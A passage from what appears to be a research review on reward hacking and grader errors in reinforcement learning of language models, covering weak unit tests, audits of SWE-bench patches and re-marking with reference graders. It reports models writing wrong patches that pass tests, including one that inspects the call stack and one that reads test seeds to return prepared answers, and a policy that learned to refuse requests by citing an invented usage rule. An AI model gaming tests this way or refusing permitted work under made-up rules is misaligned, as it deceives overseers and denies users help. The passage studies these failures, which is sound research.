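Other kinds of model graders have also failed in mathematics. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution instead of comparing the final answer with a reference. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which such a model determined the reward for whole solutions. The reward stopped tracking true accuracy, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. The researchers avoided this by using the process reward model only when every response in a group had failed the ordinary check.

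Rewording the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward from another process reward model, so style evidently accounted for much of the reward. This reward model had resisted deliberate attacks before training, so passing a robustness test didn't protect it either.

Some methods use no reference answer and instead treat the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. This works surprisingly well at the start of training. In one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. Training makes the policy's answers more alike, so wrong answers match the majority more often. A policy that always gives the same answer to a problem earns the full reward for it, even if the answer is wrong.

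The damage shows up only when someone checks the responses against the true answers. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another, the share of right answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward again rose. Adding a formal proof check on the majority answer brought results close to those of training on true answers. In one comparison, the average score on nine benchmarks was 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with true answers.

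## Weak unit tests: an audit and a preregistered training experiment

When researchers regrade a mathematics run with GPT-4o, they replace one kind of grader with another, and each makes its own mistakes. Programming allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the tasks and grading method the same and change only the tests. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has a few tests for each task. MBPP+ adds many more, over 100 for some tasks.

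Suppose the task is to write a program that checks whether the brackets in a text are balanced. A program that only compares the number of opening and closing brackets passes a weak test suite containing `(())` and `((`, but fails a stronger one that also contains `)(`. Both verdicts come from running the program, so no person or model has to judge the answer.

### Wrong patches that pass real test suites

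In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often the tests for real software repairs accept a wrong patch. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, try to pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests that a fix has to satisfy and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and it proposed up to three patches. Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

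Eleven tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 28.6%, which is the source of Gupta and Joshi's figure of 28.5%. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that on three of the 14 flagged tasks, every patch that passed was the reference fix. A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found far more gaps.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the reference fix | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
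| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of these patches are blatant, such as one that inspected the call stack to find out which test was running. Others may not be wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes, so the right-hand column is the safer one to use. On R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built for training, 2 to 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch. Rajan could not determine the exact number because the attack run had stored only excerpts of the patches.

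An attacker told to cheat finds more wrong patches than an agent trying to solve the task. Rajan also examined the training data for the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, and this data contains only patches that passed their tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the task describes. A reviewing model classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong, and the share ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the reviews are combined. A similar check of R2E-Gym's training data gave 5.4%. No person labelled these cases. A few of the wrong patches cheat as openly as the attacker did. One recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table.

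### What 134 submissions can show

Rajan then checked whether models in 134 public SWE-bench submissions passed the flagged tasks more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. The last two columns of the table give the probability that randomly chosen tasks would show a lead at least as large.

| How Rajan flagged the tasks | Tasks | Lead on flagged tasks (points) | Random tasks of equal difficulty | Random tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could also pass |
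| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4, before checking against the fix | 14 | 14.1 | 0.08 | – |
| Sonnet 4, after checking | 11 | 7.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5, one run | 28 | 28.6 | under 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Sonnet 5.5, at least two of three runs | 29 | 30.9 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

The June version presented the 14.1-point lead as evidence that leading models submit wrong patches that pass. The lead appeared in 123 of the 134 submissions, but every model attempted the same 49 tasks, so a few easy tasks among the flagged ones would raise all the scores together. Random sets of equally difficult tasks produced a lead this large 8% of the time.

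The lead on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 flagged is too large to be chance. Most of it arises because an attacker can flag only tasks whose tests it passes, and other models tend to pass those tasks too. When the comparison includes only tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, a modest lead remains in the pooled runs. The remaining lead doesn't show that the models' patches were wrong, because the pass rate includes both correct and incorrect patches that pass the tests.

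### An experiment with two suites

Rajan makes no claim about how weak tests affect a policy during training. A preregistered experiment from July 2026 tested this and is the source of the 8.37-point inflation that Gupta and Joshi cite. "Preregistered" means that the researcher fixed the main questions and the criteria for answering them before seeing the results.

The researcher trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. The original MBPP tests determined the reward in one arm, and the extra MBPP+ tests determined it in the other. Both arms used the same tasks, the same five random seeds and the same amount of computing, and ran for 400 steps. The researcher graded both arms with the stronger tests on held-out tasks, which comprised 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 from HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests. The researcher later registered criteria for a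 successful replication, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

A program that passes the weak suite but fails the strong one is best called disputed, because the strong suite was sometimes at fault.

The weak arm earned 8.37 points more reward in training. The published figures imply that the weak suite accepted about 58.8% of the programs in its arm, while the strong suite accepted about 50.4% in its own. Disputed programs account for 8.8 of the weak arm's 58.8 points. Subtracting them leaves 50.0%, slightly less than in the strong arm, so nearly all of the extra reward came from more lenient marking.

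On the held-out tasks, the strong arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75 (one-sided, 95%). The researcher had decided in advance that an upper bound below 1.5 points would rule out a serious loss, so the weak suite met the criterion. But neither arm learned much, which makes the result less reassuring. Both gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on held-out MBPP and about 1.6 on HumanEval+, or roughly two points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. With Llama, the results on held-out MBPP were too imprecise to exclude a loss of 1.5 points.

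### Finding the leaks before training

The researcher also tried to predict which tasks would reward disputed programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and the researcher ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the weak suite that fail the strong one. If ten of the 16 pass the weak suite and four of those fail the strong one, the leakiness is 40%.

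This audit flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward during training were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The pattern held for all three models:

| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed share of rewarded programs, flagged tasks minus the rest (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Rank correlation between leakiness and the disputed share | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

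For Qwen, the correlation was still 0.79 after the researcher controlled for difficulty, so difficulty does not explain it. The audit needs only one round of sampling and no training. Tasks that were leaky for one model tended to be leaky for the others, so a developer could probably reuse much of one model's audit for another.

Sixteen programs are too few to find every gap. Programs written during training revealed disputes on 74 tasks that had appeared clean in the audit, although these disputes added little to the total. Half of all disputed programs came from 18 tasks, so a developer could remove much of the problem by repairing a few suites. For some of those tasks, however, the strong suite is the one that needs repair.

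### How many disputed programs were really wrong

The weak arm with Qwen produced 2,821 disputed programs. The researcher first tried to check small samples by hand, but both attempts failed. In the second, new evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. The researcher then classified all 2,821 under written rules for recognising faults in the tests. As more of these faults were found, the share of programs judged wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%.

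In many of the other cases the strong suite had rejected a reasonable program:

- One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. MBPP+ takes its expected answers from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of its 102 tests demand results that a correct program doesn't give. For `Aaa` they demand 0, although the answer is 1.
- Another task requires a whole number as input, but three of the extra tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for whole numbers.
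- A third task involves balanced brackets and never says whether an empty text counts as balanced. The strong suite tests for it anyway, and for 60 of the 81 disputed programs this was the only test they failed.

Some other programs were correct but too slow for the strong suite's large inputs.

The 47.6% has a wide margin of error, from 36% to 61%, because disputed programs cluster on a few tasks. The share of disputed programs that were wrong rises to 81% when averaged by task instead of by program. So a few badly tested tasks produced most of the false alarms, and on a typical task most of the disputed programs were wrong. The replications gave 45.4% for DeepSeek and 62.8% for Llama, whose programs the researcher examined less thoroughly.

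About 4.2 of the 8.8 points of disputed reward therefore went to programs with confirmed bugs. Treating the strong suite as ground truth would have made the estimated inflation about twice as large. Neither figure includes bugs that both suites miss.

### Old errors or a new exploit

A policy can be rewarded for wrong programs without having learned to exploit the tests. It can keep making mistakes it made before training, and a weak test suite will keep rewarding them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes wrong programs that pass because the tests have gaps from reward hacking, in which an agent actively exploits leaked information, for example by fetching the real fix from the internet.

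If the policy were learning to exploit the weak tests, the disputed share of rewarded programs should grow during training. With Qwen, that share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. With Llama it also stayed flat, and with DeepSeek it fell slightly. Yet some updates did favor disputed programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was disputed, so the update reinforced only programs that the strong suite rejects.

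Even with flat shares, the policy could have been replacing its old mistakes with new ones that pass equally often. To check, the researcher had the untrained models write new programs for 11 tasks that kept producing disputed programs. Each task had a characteristic wrong output. The researcher kept only the new programs that passed the weak suite and failed the strong one. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common among these programs as among the disputed programs from training. Pooling the three models in other ways changes the count to 7 or 10.

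The filter is essential to this comparison because the characteristic outputs were less common among all the programs that the untrained models wrote than among the disputed programs from training. Comparing those two rates would wrongly suggest that training had taught the errors, when the weak suite had only selected them.

The control is less informative for at least five of the 11 tasks, because the audit of Qwen's programs traced most of the disputes there to faulty tests, unclear instructions or time limits. It is unsurprising that untrained models also write reasonable programs that the strong suite rejects on those tasks. Five of the other six tasks still show no increase, so the conclusion still holds, but it rests on fewer tasks. The control also compares only kinds of error, so the flat shares are needed to show whether training made those errors more frequent.

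Other checks support this conclusion. On the task with the most persistent disputes, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, whereas a policy that had found a trick would probably repeat it. A search for typical signs of cheating found none. The researcher concludes that the weak suite selected errors the models already made and did not lead them to make new ones. If so, the inflated reward is a measurement problem, and these errors are not verifier exploits.

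### How far the result reaches

Because 400 steps is a short run, the researcher registered a longer test and trained DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm. The share of groups in which every accepted program was disputed did not grow in any of the 12 runs. This result is convincing for DeepSeek, where the test was sensitive enough, but the Llama test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

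The training was also less intensive than the number of steps makes it sound. The published counts imply that each 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs, or roughly three groups of eight per task. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with decimal sums, the false-positive rate took about 12,800 responses to approach its maximum, even though the same trick worked on every problem. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so a policy that finds one by chance learns little that helps it on other tasks, and it had few chances to return to the same task.

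All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote only short functions. A larger model working on a long task has more ways to pass weak tests without completing it, and exploitation grows in some other settings.

Even if the disputed share of accepted programs stays constant at, say, 15%, the inflation in points grows as the policy improves, because more of its programs pass. In Llama's longer runs, disputed programs became slightly more common as a share of everything the policy wrote, by about 0.16 points per 100 steps on one estimate. On another estimate, the rise was not distinguishable from zero.

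### A weaker sign of harm on flagged held-out tasks

An average over 292 held-out tasks might hide harm on the ones with leaky tests. The audit found some leakiness in 47 of the 128 held-out MBPP tasks. On those 47, the Qwen policy trained with the weak suite improved less and ended 1.6 points behind the strong arm. On the other 81, there was practically no difference. A 1.6-point loss on 47 tasks lowers the average over all 292 by about 0.26 points, so the overall gap of 0.20 points is compatible with real harm limited to the leaky tasks.

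The researcher nevertheless warns against relying on this result. The registered prediction concerned the training tasks, and the researcher thought of splitting the held-out tasks only after the data came in. Five tasks account for 60% of the gap, and without them the interval includes zero. The researcher also tried 106 definitions of a leaky task. After allowing for that choice, the probability of a result this strong by chance was between 9% and 39%, depending on the method. With DeepSeek, the gap reversed, to 1.4 points in favour of the weak suite.

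### Larger models and longer tasks

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 512 software repair tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. Each arm had three seeds. One arm added 493 tests to 143 of the tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that the original tests accepted.

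On the 143 tasks, the training reward was about 13 points lower with the new tests. To see whether the policy had changed, Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from the other arm, which had not trained on them. This lowered that arm's reward by 13.2 points in one seed and 14.5 in another. The policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the other arm's policy did. Throughout training, the new tests rejected about 19% of the other arm's accepted patches. As with the small models, the weak tests inflated the reward by a fairly steady amount and the policy barely responded.

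The held-out scores changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points on two benchmarks, well within the variation between seeds. This is weaker evidence than the MBPP result, because the patches were graded with the benchmarks' original tests, which could have accepted the same kinds of wrong patch. Correcting the opposite error had a clearer benefit. Held-out scores rose by 2.4 and 2.7 points when Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes.

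*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports the contrary result, that stronger tests produced a better policy. Both arms trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with strengthened ones. After 200 steps, the strengthened-test arm solved 59.1% of held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified. The original-test arm never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most comparisons in the paper rest on a single seed, so some of the lead could be due to chance.

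Two differences between the studies might explain the disagreement. Every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests that accepted a plausible wrong patch, whereas Zhang and colleagues strengthened little more than a quarter of theirs. The *Arctic-SWE* runs also stopped using a task once all eight attempts at it had passed. By step 250, the arm with the original tests had dropped 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% in the other arm. Weak tests could therefore harm the policy by ending its practice on tasks it had not really solved, even without teaching it anything wrong.

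Better tests also improved training in studies of competition programming. In *CodeContests-O* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with improved tests solved 34.57% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, 7.47 points more than after training with the original tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) found a benefit with a 32-billion-parameter model, and *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) also reports large gains. We cannot credit all of these gains to catching wrong programs. The tests in *HARDTESTGEN* raised precision by 11.23 points and recall by 11.03, so they also stopped rejecting many correct programs, which alone could have helped the policy learn.

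## Re-marking the same answers with a different grader

Zhang and colleagues applied new tests to existing patches, and anyone who saves a policy's answers can do something similar in mathematics. In a grader swap, the developer re-marks the saved answers with a more trusted reference grader and compares the new verdicts with the original ones. This needs no extra training or new responses.

### The procedure

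1. Save the complete responses of an early and a late checkpoint to the same held-out problems, sampled with the same prompt and settings.
2. Mark both sets with the training grader and the reference grader, keeping to one version of each.
3. For each checkpoint, count the four combinations of verdicts.
4. Have people judge a random sample of the disagreements from each checkpoint, without showing them either verdict.

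The responses have to stay the same because fresh ones would add random variation. In the GSM8K experiment, the graders marked different sets of responses, which made the comparison less clear.

In the 1,000-item example, a perfect reference grader gives these counts:

| Verdicts | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 500 | 600 | +100 |
| Only the training grader accepts | 10 | 120 | +110 |
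| Only the reference grader accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both reject | 490 | 280 | −210 |

The gap between the two scores is the share of answers that only the training grader accepts minus the share that only the reference grader accepts. It grows from 1 point to 12. This 11-point increase equals the increase in accepted wrong answers, and its standard error is about one point with 1,000 test items.

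Real reference graders make mistakes, which change the result:

| Reference grader | Answers accepted, early → late | Early gap | Late gap | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 500 → 600 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Rejects 10% of right answers | 450 → 540 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Accepts half of the same wrong answers | 505 → 660 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The gap at a single checkpoint includes errors from before training as well as new ones. With the reference grader that rejects 10% of right answers, the gap is 6 points before training, and 5 of those points come from right answers it rejected. Subtracting the early gap from the late one removes most of these false alarms. One point remains because the policy gives 100 more right answers after training, and the reference grader rejects ten of them.

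If the reference grader also accepts half of the wrong answers that the training grader accepts, re-marking reveals only half of the exploit. In general, the gap between the two graders' scores grows by the increase in the training grader's inflation minus the increase in the reference grader's. If both increase equally, the gap stays the same and re-marking doesn't reveal the exploit.

The gap can also grow because the policy has learned a format. In the GSM8K run with the strict grader, the strict score gained 15.3 points relative to last-number accuracy, mostly because the policy had started to use the tags. The four counts help distinguish this from an exploit, because an exploit adds answers that only the training grader accepts, while learning a format removes answers that only the reference grader accepts.

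### What people should judge

With the reference grader that rejects 10% of right answers, the graders disagree on 60 answers early and 180 late. If people judged all of these, they would find 10 wrong answers early and 120 late, which removes the false alarm and gives the correct growth of 11 points. Judging a sample is usually enough. A sample of 60 from the 180 late disagreements would include about 40 wrong answers, which gives an estimate of 120 wrong answers among the 180, with a standard error of about nine.

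*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to finished models. Five models answered 4,181 olympiad-level problems, and two language-model graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, marked the answers. The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%, but gave it nearly the same overall score because the disagreements largely cancelled out. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. They found a faulty problem or reference answer in 14, and Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. It must therefore have accepted many wrong answers as well as rejecting right ones, though this wasn't visible in the overall scores.

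Checking only the cases where two graders disagree misses the mistakes they share. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) gives an example from electricity forecasting, where a team could publish either the error figure quoted in a report or the one in the latest notebook. The two figures differed for five of 48 reports, and recomputing them from the original records showed that both were wrong all five times. The two sources are therefore equally accurate across the 48 reports, but the team can't tell from these five checks how often both give the same wrong figure in the other 43.

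In the 1,000-item example with the reference grader that accepts half of the wrong answers, 60 of the 660 late answers that both graders accept are wrong. A random sample of 100 from this group would include about nine wrong answers, compared with one before training, so it is worth having people judge some of the agreements too. If all 100 are right, the share of wrong answers in the group is probably below 3%.

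Human verdicts also need checking. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit in which two annotators judged 200 cases without seeing the intended labels. They agreed on 96.0% of all cases, but on only 14 of the 16 from a group chosen for its higher risk of error. Answers that two graders mark differently are probably harder than average too, so a developer should expect annotators to disagree on some of them and have someone settle those cases.

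### Graders that make the same mistakes

How much of an exploit the swap reveals depends on how independent the reference grader's mistakes are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli calculated the number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the whole panel:

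effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing a model from another company does not solve the problem. The average error correlation was 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60. Given their error rates, this means that when Claude was wrong, Gemini was also wrong about 74% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. If a reference grader accepted 74% of the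 wrong answers that the training grader accepts, switching graders in the 1,000-item example would reveal about 3 of the 11 points.

These figures may not carry over to mathematics, where people rarely dispute the right answer. Kohli found a similar result, 1.99 effective votes, when the same judges chose the better of two responses. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports much more varied mistakes. Three leading models checked whether long research reports and coding work met written criteria, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding work. Some models were consistently stricter than others. A developer therefore has to measure the overlap on their own task.

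An overlap that is low before training may rise during it, because some of the answers that training makes more common may also pass the reference grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed this with open-ended requests with no reference answer. They trained smaller judges on scores from 0 to 9 given by a large model, gpt-oss-120b. The smaller judges rewarded the policies during training, and gpt-oss-120b marked the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

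When the training judge gave a score directly, the comparison worked as intended. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while those from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose, which looked like real improvement. Liu and colleagues then read over 100 responses from a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused the request, cited an invented usage rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. Rewriting the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target this pattern did not help.

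GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also gave such responses high scores. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, it scored this policy at 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Re-marking the responses with this second judge would therefore have repeated the mistake. However, policies trained from two other models scored lower on this benchmark.

The failure may be partly due to how the judges were related. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, gpt-oss-120b's marks exposed the exploit again. GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues' reference grader, had helped select the training data for the grader that their policy exploited, but its scores still revealed the collapse. Re-marking with a different grader may therefore be less reliable when the two graders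 share reasoning than when they share only verdicts, but a few runs on different tasks aren't enough to settle this. GPT-4.1 also made the same mistake without any such connection.

Mathematics offers some protection against this exploit, since a refusal contains no answer for a rule-based grader to match. But mathematical graders can still share a mistake if they rely on the same faulty reference answer. One problem in Ballon and colleagues' set asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs but omits others, such as 9 and 2, for which 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference answer. A policy that learned to give the four listed pairs would pass any grader that followed the same instructions.

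### Disagreements without an exploit

Changing the grader can also change scores when the policy has exploited nothing. The two Math-Verify settings that disagreed on 49.9% of Xin's equivalent rewrites differ only in whether they look for an answer in LaTeX, the mathematical typesetting language, or as a plain expression. They accepted 79.9% and 53.8% of the rewrites in their scope. Every rewrite was correct, so the difference doesn't measure a policy's mathematical ability.

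Comparing two checkpoints removes this problem only if the policy keeps writing its answers the same way. Suppose the reference grader rejects any answer followed by a full stop, and the share of right answers with a full stop rises from 5% to 15% during training. In the 1,000-item example, it would reject 25 right answers early and 90 late. The gap would grow by 6.5 points with no additional wrong answers, and only someone who read the disagreements would notice.

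A grader that fails to return a verdict can cause a similar false alarm. Xin's grader with the numerical tolerance returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, including every rewrite of a set or interval. If the developer counts these failures as rejections, a policy that starts writing more answers as intervals will appear to have found an exploit. Counting missing verdicts separately avoids this.

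Language-model graders also give inconsistent verdicts on the same answer. According to *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, although these changes explained almost none of the variation in overall scores. Marking the same responses twice with the same grader shows how much disagreement to expect from chance. Tu and colleagues recommend a stress test in which the developer marks the same outputs under several prompts or instruction orders and reports the spread in scores.

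Even a documented software update can change scores. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that lets users re-mark old results under new grading code. On its airline tasks, the new criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. If a developer marked the early checkpoint before such an update and the late one after it, the update alone could widen or narrow the gap between their scores.

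Two graders can also agree almost perfectly. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked 437,508 answers to cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-marked the same saved answers. The two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. When graders agree this closely, an increase of even two or three points in the gap between their scores would stand out.

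### Choosing a reference grader for mathematics

| Reference grader | What it misses or gets wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter rules | Reject right answers in unfamiliar forms and repeat errors in the reference answers |
| Symbolic check | Returns no verdict on forms it cannot read, and may accept near misses if it allows a tolerance |
| Language model from another family | May accept the same odd or persuasive responses, and its verdicts can change with the prompt |
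| Person | Can spot a faulty problem, but is slow and makes mistakes on hard cases |
| Formal proof | Shows that a formal statement is true, which may not be what the problem asked |

Rule-based graders can reject correct answers because of formatting differences. In a manual audit, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that Math-Verify had rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference answer was `\frac{1}{4}`, although the two commands differ only in the size of the printed fraction. Math-Verify and another grader also both rejected the answer C because the reference answer was `\text{(C)}`.

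When the grader is a language model, the choice of model alone affects the score. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) found that switching graders changed scores on mathematical problems from wireless engineering by 3.4 to 9.3 points, though the leading models stayed in the same order. The paper notes that this range measures how sensitive scores are to the choice of grader, not how accurate any grader is. A gap of that size between two graders at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of an exploit.

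Formal proof is an appealing reference because a program checks every step, but errors can enter when the problem and answer are translated into formal language. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic translation system with 84.5% precision, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepts are wrong. Having a model or a person check the translation helps only partly. In *Fyan* (2026), a language-model judge approved a formal statement that was false because of a misplaced delimiter in a sum, and human experts approved another statement that needed repair.

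A less accurate reference grader can be more useful. At the late checkpoint of the 1,000-item example, the strict grader, which rejects 10% of right answers, and the lenient grader, which accepts half of the wrong ones, each make 60 mistakes. At the early checkpoint, the strict grader makes 50 mistakes and the lenient one makes five. The lenient grader is therefore more accurate across the two checkpoints, even though it misses half of the exploit.

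A reference grader works better if it is unlikely to accept the wrong answers the training grader might accept. For a run trained with a language-model judge, plain rules are a good choice because they rarely accept a stray symbol or a stock phrase. For a run trained with a numerical tolerance, exact comparison would reject near misses. People can then check the stricter grader's rejections for right answers.

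### Public re-marking of finished models

Hugging Face carried out the largest public re-marking in mathematics when it replaced its leaderboard grader with Math-Verify. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other subjects, the top four stayed in place while many other models rose by 200 places or more. The new ranking mainly corrects cases where the old grader marked right answers wrong.

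A reference grader can also become outdated as models improve. *Omni-MATH* (2024) introduced Omni-Judge and reported that this grader ranked models in the same order as GPT-4o did. When Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini on newer models, the order changed and Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place. The two graders differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored three models 6.7 to 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and the other two 2.3 and 3.9 points higher.

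In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed apparent model failures on several benchmarks. On three sets drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to the grader or the benchmark and four to the model. One rule-based grader had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last to first of three models on that grader's benchmark, but the corrected scores were within three points of each other and came from 87 of the original 100 questions.

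For these three sets, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. This is a sensible way to find unfair rejections, but finding exploits would require reviewers to check accepted answers for wrong ones. All of these re-markings show that changing the grader can change a ranking. However, they compare finished models rather than early and late checkpoints of one run, so they don't show whether training made accepted wrong answers more common.

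### What to report about a grader

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would make such comparisons easier. For graders, they recommend reporting:

- the grader's identity, version and settings for extracting answers, and the share of responses on which it returns a verdict;
- the grader used for evaluation, listed separately from the one used in training;
- the rates of accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, or Youden's index with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training;
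- whether the errors look random or systematic, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections tested separately;
- the results of deliberate attempts to fool any language-model grader;
- the share of invalid responses;
- a trusted grader's score beside the training reward;
- results broken down by problem and category.

They also ask researchers to check the reference answers and publish the grader's verdicts and code. Anyone who wants to repeat a swap with a different reference grader will also need the saved responses from both checkpoints, because the new grader has to mark the responses themselves.

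## Following the items that the policy newly gets credit for

Saved responses from two checkpoints also let a developer see how the result on each item changed. The change in average accuracy shows only gains minus losses. If true accuracy on 1,000 items rises from 50% to 60%, the policy may have learned 100 items and lost none, or learned 500 and lost 400.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures what models forget when further training adds new skills. It compares each item before and after training and counts gains and losses separately, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. If the grader is lenient, the comparison also has to separate accepted answers that are right from accepted answers that are wrong.

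### A transition table for the 1,000-item example

In the 1,000-item example, suppose 110 items go from rejected to right, 100 go from rejected to accepted wrong, 10 go from right to accepted wrong, and nothing else changes. The rows below show states before training, and the columns show states after.

| | Right after | Accepted wrong after | Rejected after | Total before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
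| Right before | 490 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Accepted wrong before | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejected before | 110 | 100 | 280 | 490 |
| Total after | 600 | 120 | 280 | 1,000 |

The training grader gives the first two states the same verdict. It passed 510 items both times, failed 280 both times, newly credited 210 and stopped crediting none, which looks like pure progress. But 100 of the 210 newly credited items (48%) are wrong, compared with 120 of all 720 accepted items (17%).

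The 10 items that went from right answers to wrong answers the training grader accepts are marked correct both times, so only a second grader reveals the change. They might be long multiplications that the policy used to work out exactly and now rounds. For such cases, checking whether the early and late answers match exactly takes little work and can serve as the second grader. If a problem has only one right answer and the policy gave two different answers, at least one is wrong, even if both passed.

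A real table needs a fourth state for right answers that the grader rejects. The example leaves this state out by setting r to 0. Without this state, a change in format can look like learning or forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in coding might answer a question about a president and then keep writing code, which made its answer hard to extract.

### New credits in medical and science training

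Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many new credits were undeserved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". The training grader decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met.

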